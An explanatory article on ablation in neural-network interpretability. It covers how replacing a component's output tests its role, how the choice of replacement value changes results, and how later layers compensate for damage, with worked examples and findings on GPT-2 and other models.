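# What ablation results can show about a network's capabilities when the network compensates for damage

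## What is an ablation, and what is it meant to show about an ability?

An ablation replaces the output of one part of a trained neural network with an uninformative value while the network runs. Researchers then measure what changes, usually a test score. The word comes from surgery and the reasoning from the study of damaged brains. If a network does arithmetic well when intact and badly with one part ablated, that part was presumably involved in arithmetic. Drawing further conclusions is harder because networks often compensate for the damage and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

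Pierre Flourens, an early nineteenth-century French physiologist, removed pieces of animals' nervous systems and watched what the animals could no longer do. Broca and Wernicke later reasoned in a similar way about human patients. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, a review, retells the famous twentieth-century case of H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for doing so. The review calls the method only quasi-experimental, because nobody can rule out that something was already wrong with the brain before the injury. This problem doesn't arise with networks, because a researcher can run the same network on the same input before and after damaging it, as often as needed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability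 (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), presents ablation as the counterpart of the brain lesion.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Much of the field uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of artificial neurons). The attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP layer works on each position separately.

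Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components read from that sum. For a single block,

stream after the block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

At the end, the model multiplies the final sum by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes that token as the next one. A normalisation step comes just before the multiplication, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that if its scale factor is held fixed, the logits are a plain sum of the individual layers' contributions. One can therefore calculate how much of the logit for "Rome" came from the attention layer in block 18.

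Researchers ablate whole layers, single attention heads, single neurons, or directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. The word "component" covers all of these.

### Ablation as an intervention

McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal graph. Its nodes are the components' outputs, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second takes the first as input. An ablation cuts the arrows leading into one node and sets that node to a value the researcher chooses. In do-operator notation, do(A = ã) means "set A to ã, regardless of its inputs". ã may be zero, an average, or the component's output on some other input, and the choice can change the result.

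Two quantities follow. Let x be the prompt, M all the other components, and m(x) the values they take in the undisturbed run. Then

total effect = logit(x | do(A = ã)) − logit(x)

direct effect = logit(x | do(A = ã, M = m(x))) − logit(x).

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of changing A, which includes the effects of any changes this causes in downstream components. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds all other components at their original values, so that the change can reach the output only through A's direct connection to it.

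The distinction between direct and total effects was in use before it was applied to networks. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which encourages thrombosis, so its total effect on thrombosis combines a direct harm with an indirect benefit. The two could cancel, and a trial that measured only the total effect would make the pill look harmless. Pearl also explains that this kind of direct effect is hard to measure in people because one would have to observe the same patients both with and without treatment. In a network, we can observe both conditions by doing one extra run.

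A component in a language model can also have a large total effect but no direct effect. If it acts at an earlier token, its output can reach the final prediction only through a later attention head.

The two quantities agree when no other component changes its output in response to the ablation. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary", head B adds 1.5 and MLP layer C adds 0.5, for a total of 5.0. Suppose too that the logit of "John" stays at 2.5, and that none of the three components depends on the others' outputs. Replacing outputs with zero then gives these results:

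| Ablated | Logit of "Mary" | Direct effect | Total effect | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.0 | – | – | Mary |
| A | 2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | John |
| B | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Mary |
| C | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Mary |
| B and C | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | Mary |

Here ablation works as intended. Each drop equals what the ablated component contributed, and ablating B and C together causes the sum of their separate drops.

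### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that set keeps its normal outputs. Whether a component is necessary or a set is sufficient depends on the values used to replace the normal outputs and on the inputs tested. Necessity also depends on which other components are still in place.

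In the table, head A is necessary for the answer "Mary", because without it the logit of "Mary" is 2.0, below the 2.5 for "John". A is also sufficient, since it gives "Mary" 3.0 on its own. Both results depend on the logit of "John", even though A always contributes 3.0. If the logit of "John" were 3.2, A would still be necessary but no longer sufficient. If it were 1.5, A would be sufficient but no longer necessary, because B and C together give "Mary" 2.0.

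So a component may contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on prompts of the John-and-Mary kind, and identified internal features (directions in activation space) that respond to particular names. Ablating one such feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating the top five together lowered the average lead from 3.71 to 3.47, but the model still got 98.4% of the prompts right, so accuracy alone would have shown almost no effect. The paper calls the features "contributory rather than necessary", which seems correct.

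Whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour also depends on how it combines with other components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare two small imaginary circuits. A circuit is a set of components proposed as the mechanism of some behaviour. In the first, the output needs both A and B, so disabling either breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one of them in a broken run does not bring it back. In the second, either A or B is enough to produce the output, so disabling one changes nothing, and restoring one in a broken run brings the behaviour back. Ablating one component at a time would therefore find both parts of the first circuit and neither part of the second.

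*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter notion of sufficiency, which requires every subset of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the output on a given input. Removing all the unimportant components at once is a weaker test. It can miss, for instance, two components that cancel each other, because removing both is harmless while removing only one leaves the other's effect uncancelled.

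### From image networks to a standard of evidence

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) did much to bring lesion-style reasoning into deep learning. It examined three image classifiers: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for the CIFAR-10 image set, and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues set the activity of single units to zero, then of more and more units in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with unshuffled labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

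They then turned to units that respond strongly to one class of image, such as a unit that is active mainly for cats. Researchers had often pointed to such units as explanations of what a network does. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity index,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean activity for all the others. The index runs from 0 to 1. If selective units did the important work, ablating them should have hurt most. In the digit network the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was a negligible 0.095, and in the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. What looked meaningful to an observer was a poor guide to what the network relied on.

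However, that result concerns overall performance. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), found that single units can matter a good deal for accuracy on particular classes but little for overall accuracy. The same ablation can therefore make a unit seem important or unimportant, depending on which score is used.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued for this sort of test as a general principle. They criticized the field for relying on attractive pictures and on hypotheses that no result could refute. As an example, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test, so they replaced it with the claim that such neurons are necessary for the best test accuracy, which predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. Their strongest version predicts that ablating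 neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on images that contain round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also proposed comparing that loss with the loss from ablating directions spread over many neurons.

McGrath and colleagues later cited Leavitt and Morcos's paper as having suggested ablation as a "gold standard" for evidence in interpretability, which is somewhat stronger than what the paper said. Leavitt and Morcos made ablation the test of necessity, but warned that ablating single neurons cannot show whether a property is sufficient or whether a network had to learn it in the first place. Removing a neuron from a network that was trained with it is different from training a network without it. Their companion study, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. One CIFAR-10 network had about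 a twentieth of the usual selectivity and lost only about 2% in accuracy. Whether a particular trained network needs a property is therefore a separate question from whether any network needs something like it, and ablation bears on the first.

Views still differ on how strong ablation evidence is. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls head ablation "the strongest available method" for establishing causal relationships in networks, while acknowledging caveats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, asks for more than ablation before accepting a circuit. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, copying its normal activity into a failing run should restore it, and a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it. These results should also hold on new examples.

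### The standard inference and its assumptions

Stripped down, the usual argument from an ablation to an ability runs as follows.

1. Choose a part P of the network, and a test T that is meant to measure an ability A.
2. Score the intact network on T.
3. Replace the output of P and score the network on T again.
4. The score falls, so P made a difference to the score.
5. Therefore the network needs P for A.

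*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states the fourth step as follows: if performance degrades, "that head must have been contributing causally". This is right if it means only that P had a nonzero total effect, at least when the drop is more than noise. The fifth step needs four further assumptions: that nothing else in the network changes, that nothing else could do P's job, that the damage affects only A, and that T measures A.

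The table above satisfied the first assumption by construction. In real networks, later components read what earlier ones wrote, so they may react to damage, and McGrath and colleagues found later layers that partly offset the loss of an earlier one. Even in a very small network, a larger lesion can do less harm than a smaller one it includes. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a compact network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where it averaged 337 points against 148 for random play. Silencing its neuron 0, along with all eleven of that neuron's connections, had little effect, but cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single cut. No weights changed, and the network did not relearn. A plausible explanation is that a neuron without its self-connection keeps sending wrong signals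 to the rest of the network, while a silent one sends none. When the researchers averaged over many combinations of lesions, neuron 0 was the most influential neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos note that a network may hold a critical property in several neurons at once, so that ablating any one of them shows little. Inferring that a neuron isn't needed because performance didn't drop is valid only if there are no such copies. Brain researchers met this problem long ago. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes Grobstein, who reviewed lesion work by Lashley and others and concluded that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour, but not necessary for it. The paper itself, however, allows that a lesion can show necessity if its link to the symptom is stable over time and the same across individuals.

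The third assumption is specificity, meaning that removing P harms A much more than it harms other abilities. Neuroscientists look for it with a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs speech but spares vision, for example, and damage to another region does the opposite. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early video game console. In simulation, they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors passed the specificity test, since disabling one of them stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude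 that such a transistor is specific to that game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game depended on an operation that the other two did not need.

The last assumption is that the test measures only the ability being studied. A multiple-choice arithmetic test also requires the model to read the question and name the letter of its choice. An ablation that disrupts only the model's ability to name the letter can reduce the score to chance without affecting its arithmetic.

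## How much does the result depend on what replaces the removed part?

The formulas for total and direct effects don't specify the replacement value, ã. A researcher has to choose one, since even omitting the output amounts to adding a vector of zeros to the residual stream.

To see how much the choice of replacement matters, suppose a component A outputs 5 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. Later components turn this number into an answer. The logit of "true" minus the logit of "false" is 2 × (output − 4), which is +2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one. Half of the test statements are true, and the intact model judges every test statement correctly.

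### Five replacement values

A(x) is the component's output on prompt x, M(x) is the intact model's prediction, and M(x, a) is the model's prediction on x after a researcher sets the component's output to a. X and X′ are prompts drawn independently at random from the test set, and E is the average over such draws.

**Zero ablation** sets ã = 0 to test what the model does when the component adds nothing to the residual stream. In the example, the lead of "true" becomes −8 on every statement, so the model calls everything false with near certainty. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral output to be zero.

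**Mean ablation** uses ã = E[A(X′)], the component's average output over the test prompts or some other reference set. It tests what happens when the component writes the same typical value for every prompt. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, so the lead becomes 0 and the model does no better than chance.

**Resample ablation** replaces the component's output with ã = A(X′), its output on another prompt picked at random. It shows what happens when the output belongs to the wrong prompt. Whether a statement is true or false, it gets a 5 half the time and a 3 half the time.

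**Counterfactual ablation** uses ã = A(π(x)), where π pairs each prompt with a near-copy that differs in the detail that determines the correct answer. It measures how much the model's answer depends on that detail through this component. If the partner of "Paris is in France" is "Paris is in Italy", A's outputs of 5 and 3 are swapped, and the model gets every statement wrong. A's output still shows perfectly whether the statement is true, but with the two values reversed. Researchers often prefer a neutral partner, such as a John-and-Mary prompt with unrelated names substituted. Some papers also use "resample ablation" for this method.

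**Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, uses the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the intact one. The question is how well the rest of the model could do without any information about the prompt from this component. In the example a* is 4, the same as the mean.

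The table also includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and ablated models' probabilities, which is a finer measure than accuracy and is 0 when the ablation doesn't change the probabilities.

| Replacement | Output on a true statement | Output on a false statement | Accuracy | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.64 |
| mean | 4 | 4 | 50% (guessing) | 0.33 |
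| resample | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3 | 50% | 0.76 |
| counterfactual | 3 | 5 | 0% | 1.52 |
| optimal | 4 | 4 | 50% (guessing) | 0.33 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation give the same accuracy, although zero ablation produces eleven times the divergence of mean ablation. The accuracies differ if 90% of the test statements are true. The mean then rises to 4.8, and the mean-ablated model answers "true" every time and scores 90%. The zero-ablated model still answers "false" every time and scores 10%, while resampling gives 82%. A researcher could therefore report a drop of 10, 18 or 90 points, depending on the method, for the only component that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

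This is because A's output has a constant part, 4, and a part that varies with the prompt, +1 or −1. Zero ablation removes both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. The result therefore also depends on which reference prompts are used. If they are all true statements, A's mean output is 5, and replacing A's output with that mean changes nothing on true statements.

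### Damage from the replacement itself

The intact component never outputs 0 or 4. Training fixed the rule 2 × (output − 4) only at 3 and 5, and in a real network the later components might do anything at other values. Resampling avoids unfamiliar values but can create unfamiliar combinations, such as a 3 from A alongside other components' normal responses to a true statement. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from putting the network into a state that no prompt produces (the off-distribution objection to ablation).

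The objection predates the work on transformer components. It arose over methods that delete words or pixels from a model's input to see which ones mattered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) traces the objection's most concrete form to Hooker and colleagues, who argued that one cannot tell whether a model does worse because it lost information or because the altered input is unlike its training data.

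Hase and colleagues don't accept the argument in that form. They reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model. They object instead that the explanation can fail to reflect what the model learned from data, as people expect it to. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words and never sees the special "mask" token in training. An explanation that replaces a word with that token depends on how the classifier responds to it. Because no training example shaped that response, random initial weights and other incidental choices largely determine it. Hase and colleagues propose including inputs with missing words in the training data, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

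This remedy carries over poorly to internal components. Training a network with dropout, which sets random units to zero, would let later layers learn to treat zero as a sign of missing information, but Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network, and one with an incentive to spread each computation over many components. Requiring realistic internal states would rule out almost every ablation, because the values of neurons in the same layer nearly determine one another, and changing almost any one of them creates a combination that would not otherwise occur. The important question is how much of the measured damage comes from the unnatural state.

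### Optimal ablation as an attempt to separate the two

Li and Janson divide the damage into deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later components no longer receive the information about the prompt that the ablated component carried. In spoofing, the replacement value gives them misleading information, so the model treats the prompt as a different prompt, or conflicting signals push it into states that never arose in training. Resampling in the example causes the first kind of spoofing. A model that merely lacked A's information would split its probability evenly, at a divergence of 0.33. The resampled model gives a confident wrong answer half the time, which raises the average divergence to 0.76. The value 3 is ordinary, so using ordinary values doesn't prevent spoofing.

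If importance is supposed to reflect deletion alone, the best replacement is the one that adds the least spoofing, which is the reason to look for the least harmful constant, a*. Zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less damage than a*. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. A resampled value is a constant chosen at random without regard to the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants produce, which can't be lower than the minimum. None of these replacements carries any information about the particular prompt, so any damage beyond that of a* must be spoofing.

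There is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. If the later computation were linear and the loss were squared distance, the mean would already be optimal, but a transformer's later computation is usually far from linear.

The comparison covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, ablated one at a time on John-and-Mary prompts. Damage here means the average divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the intact model's.

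| Replacement | Mean damage per component | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of it, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the damage under zero ablation and about two thirds under mean ablation. The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson consider a well-built counterfactual the best of the older methods, because a value taken from a near-copy of the prompt rarely conflicts with the rest of the network. Optimal ablation came closest to the counterfactual ranking, and zero ablation was furthest from it.

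They also searched for circuits, keeping 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections between components and ablating the others. The best circuit had 32% lower divergence with optimal constants in the ablated connections than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. The advantage over means and resampled values is partly expected, since optimal ablation is designed to give the smallest loss. The advantage over counterfactual values is more informative, because optimal ablation isn't guaranteed to beat a replacement that depends on the prompt.

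Optimal ablation has weaknesses too. If a component always carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that signals "unknown" to later components, so some spoofing remains. Li and Janson also concede that the optimised constant may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because dormant alternatives would waste capacity, but that is not very reassuring given how often networks compensate for damage. A small loss under optimal ablation shows that the rest of the model can do the task without the component's information, given a favourable constant, but not that the intact model does the task without that information.

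### Where the choice changed the findings

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reversed the usual ablation. They corrupted the prompt, then restored one part of the network to its normal values and measured how far this recovered the right answer. They corrupted the prompt either by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors representing the key words or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the noise produced a clear peak in recovery around layer 16, which would suggest that MLP layers there are central to recalling facts. The peak was two to five times as high as with replaced words, where it hardly stood out. On John-and-Mary prompts in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

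Zhang and Nanda also looked for why noise and swapping gave different results. Certain late heads in GPT-2 small normally copy the right name, giving it an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles, while noise spread the attention almost evenly over the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that influence these late ones recovered all of the model's lead for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping rather than noise gave the sharper peaks. They recommend swapping when a suitable replacement input exists.

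Miller and colleagues tested how far such choices affect a circuit's faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues had proposed a circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, and had scored it by ablating everything outside it. The score is

faithfulness = 100 × (lead of the right name with only the circuit intact) / (lead in the full model).

The original procedure used mean ablation and gave a score of 87%. The score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced means with resampled values, and also when they ablated components at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. It rose when they ablated connections rather than whole components, to a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the supposed circuit favoured the wrong name. Even with the procedure fixed, scores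 for individual prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average could hide a circuit that fits few prompts well.

Even when researchers know the program a network runs, which circuit counts as correct depends on what replaces the removed part. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training them. One such model computes, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt of a given length. A circuit can omit this connection under resampling, which preserves that information, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit that zero ablation requires as the correct answer. They used it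 to judge three search algorithms based on resampling, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Measured against the circuit that resampling requires, all three algorithms made no errors.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", and the compiled model supports this. On John-and-Mary prompts, the model must work out both that a name comes next and which name it is. Zero ablation tests both abilities. Mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name tests only the second, because the averaged activations preserve the information that a name comes next.

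The choice of replacement also affects how much of a model researchers can remove. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and permanently removed each component whose ablation made little difference to how well the model supplied the third letter of an acronym, as in "Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they shrank it by 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving every MLP layer but only two attention heads.

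García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to zero ablation giving later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. But mean ablation replaces each head's output with a fixed vector, and the model may need those vectors because they hold information common to all acronym prompts. Both explanations predict that zero ablation requires a larger circuit, so the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

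### Where it hardly mattered

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports a case in which the choice of replacement value made little difference. He trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and, for each prediction, identified the single MLP neurons and single attention-head channels that contributed most to the predicted token's logit. Replacing their values with zero changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that a large contribution is lost whichever value replaces it.

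In the reverse test he kept only those components and replaced all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were means and 3% when they were resampled values. Most of what the model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing the other components removes that effect. The model can then predict the same token for reasons that have little to do with the components that remain.

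Other work has found similarly small differences between zeros and means when removing selected parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The score dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap well within the variation between samples of questions. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models adapted to low-resource languages, the selected heads remained important when zeros were used instead of means, but scores from keeping only those heads varied more.

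These results may differ from those of Li and Janson, who found large differences even for single components, partly because the researchers ablated different components and measured different things. Li and Janson averaged over every head and MLP layer, including many that matter little to the task. Removing one of those deletes little information, so spoofing can account for nearly all of the small measured loss. Oskin and the Llama study chose components because they mattered, so the lost information may outweigh every other effect. They also measured changed predictions or test scores, which can match across replacement methods even when the underlying probabilities differ, as in the balanced version of the true-or-false example. The number of replacements probably matters too, because keeping only a few components means replacing thousands of others, and the errors from those replacements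 can add up.

In many models the mean output is already close to zero, so replacing an output with its mean is nearly the same as replacing it with zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated grammar-related units in seven models and compared the resulting losses of accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where average activity was around a ten-thousandth or less, the losses under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much of the evidence that the choice of replacement matters comes from GPT-2 models, so it may overstate the problem for other families, although Gemma's correlation was also lower, at 0.766. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods were also nearly equivalent when replacing weights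 instead of outputs, because the average weight was so small that using it in place of zero hardly changed the damage.

It therefore helps to check a component's average output before comparing an ablation result with someone else's. In the true-or-false example, zero ablation also changes the output most, by 3 or 5, compared with 1 for mean ablation, and it can alter the scale that the normalisation step applies to everything else. If a score falls under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the model may need the component's usual output but no information from it about the particular prompt. For example, if A output 5 on every statement and another component distinguished true from false, zero ablation could make the model call every statement false, while mean ablation would change nothing.

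## How do other parts of a network change when one is removed?

A well-chosen replacement value limits the harm that the replacement itself does, but later components still respond to their changed inputs, and their response often makes up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, whatever the mechanism. It violates the standard inference's first assumption, that nothing else in the network changes, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

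### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while trying to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This is the John-and-Mary task from the earlier sections. It is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, while "John" is the subject and occurs twice. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

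One can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, counted from 0, and the second is the head's place within it. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

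Wang and colleagues found the name movers by changing each head's output only along the route to the logits that bypasses other attention heads. This nearly isolates the head's direct effect, though MLP layers along the route may also respond. By this measure, the three heads produced most of the answer, so ablating all three should have removed most of the lead of "Mary" over "John". Replacing their outputs with mean outputs from sentences with three unrelated names reduced the lead by only 5%.

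When they repeated the search in the damaged model, they found other heads that directly raised the model's score for the right name. They chose the eight strongest and called them backup name-mover heads. These eight had behaved differently from one another in the undamaged model. Four resembled ordinary name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

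The intact model's performance provided no reason to include these heads in the circuit. A smaller circuit without these and some other heads came within 0.1 logits of the full model's lead, whereas the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues found the smaller circuit's fault only when they ablated the same heads in both the circuit and the model. The model then kept far more of its lead than the circuit did.

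Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, have since measured the backup heads' compensation more directly. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads, which were already active, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers again but froze the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. This is better evidence of compensation than the rise alone, because it shows that the rise had kept the lead from falling further.

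The drop from freezing was still only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backup heads had gained, so other components must have reacted to the freezing. Wang and colleagues' list of eight heads also seems to be incomplete. Gong and colleagues picked their own eight heads, whose ablation mattered much more once the name movers were gone, and freezing these caused a drop of 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads caused a drop of 0.27, with a large spread.

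### What happens across a whole model

Wang and colleagues did not know whether this compensation would appear in other models or on other tasks. They had studied GPT-2 small, which is a small model, on indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, which are very uniform. They also suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which trains a network to work when some of its parts are disabled.

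McGrath and colleagues looked for such changes in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they ran the model normally and calculated how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the logit of the model's top token. Then they resample-ablated one layer and calculated the contributions again. Results varied widely between single replacements, so they averaged over 15 of them. Information flows only forwards through the layers, so ablating a layer cannot change earlier ones, and any later layer whose contribution differs between the two runs must have reacted to the ablation.

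They found that, for most prompts and layers, the direct effect of losing a layer's own contribution was larger than the total effect of ablating the layer. They had expected ablation to do at least as much harm, because it also deprives later layers of information they may need. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would have been a poor guide to their ranking by the other.

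Comparing the two runs layer by layer showed which layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several later MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the top token's logit (erasure, one of the mechanisms in the next section), and they lowered it less after the ablation.

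To measure the total response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all later layers:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (contribution after ablation − contribution before).

For each ablated layer, they plotted this sum against the layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the share of the lost contribution that later layers restore. The variance explained by the line measures how reliably the size of the response follows the size of the loss across prompts.

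Suppose a layer contributes 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts. If later layers make up 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 logits after the layer is removed, a line fitted to compensation against contribution has a slope of 0.7 and explains 100% of the variance. If they make up only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 logits, the slope is 0.1 and 90% of the loss remains, but the line still explains 100% of the variance.

In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, where the effect was strongest, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. Past layer 13 the slope was below 1 at every layer, so repair was incomplete. The paper's 92% figure for layer 23 of 32 is variance explained. It means that the direct effect of layer 23 on a given prompt predicts the later response very well, not that the model recovered 92% of what it lost. McGrath and colleagues also attribute that 92% to the Hydra effect, which is confusing because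 their own analysis shows that nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers. Later attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

The 70% figure applies to only part of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because everything later builds on them. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond to an ablation.

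McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are only slightly more varied than IOI sentences. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one head at a time while the model read The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They followed the logit of the correct next token and defined

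self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect, as defined in the first section. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation, which usually brings a head's direct contribution to the logit close to zero. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, the direct effect of ablating it is then about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

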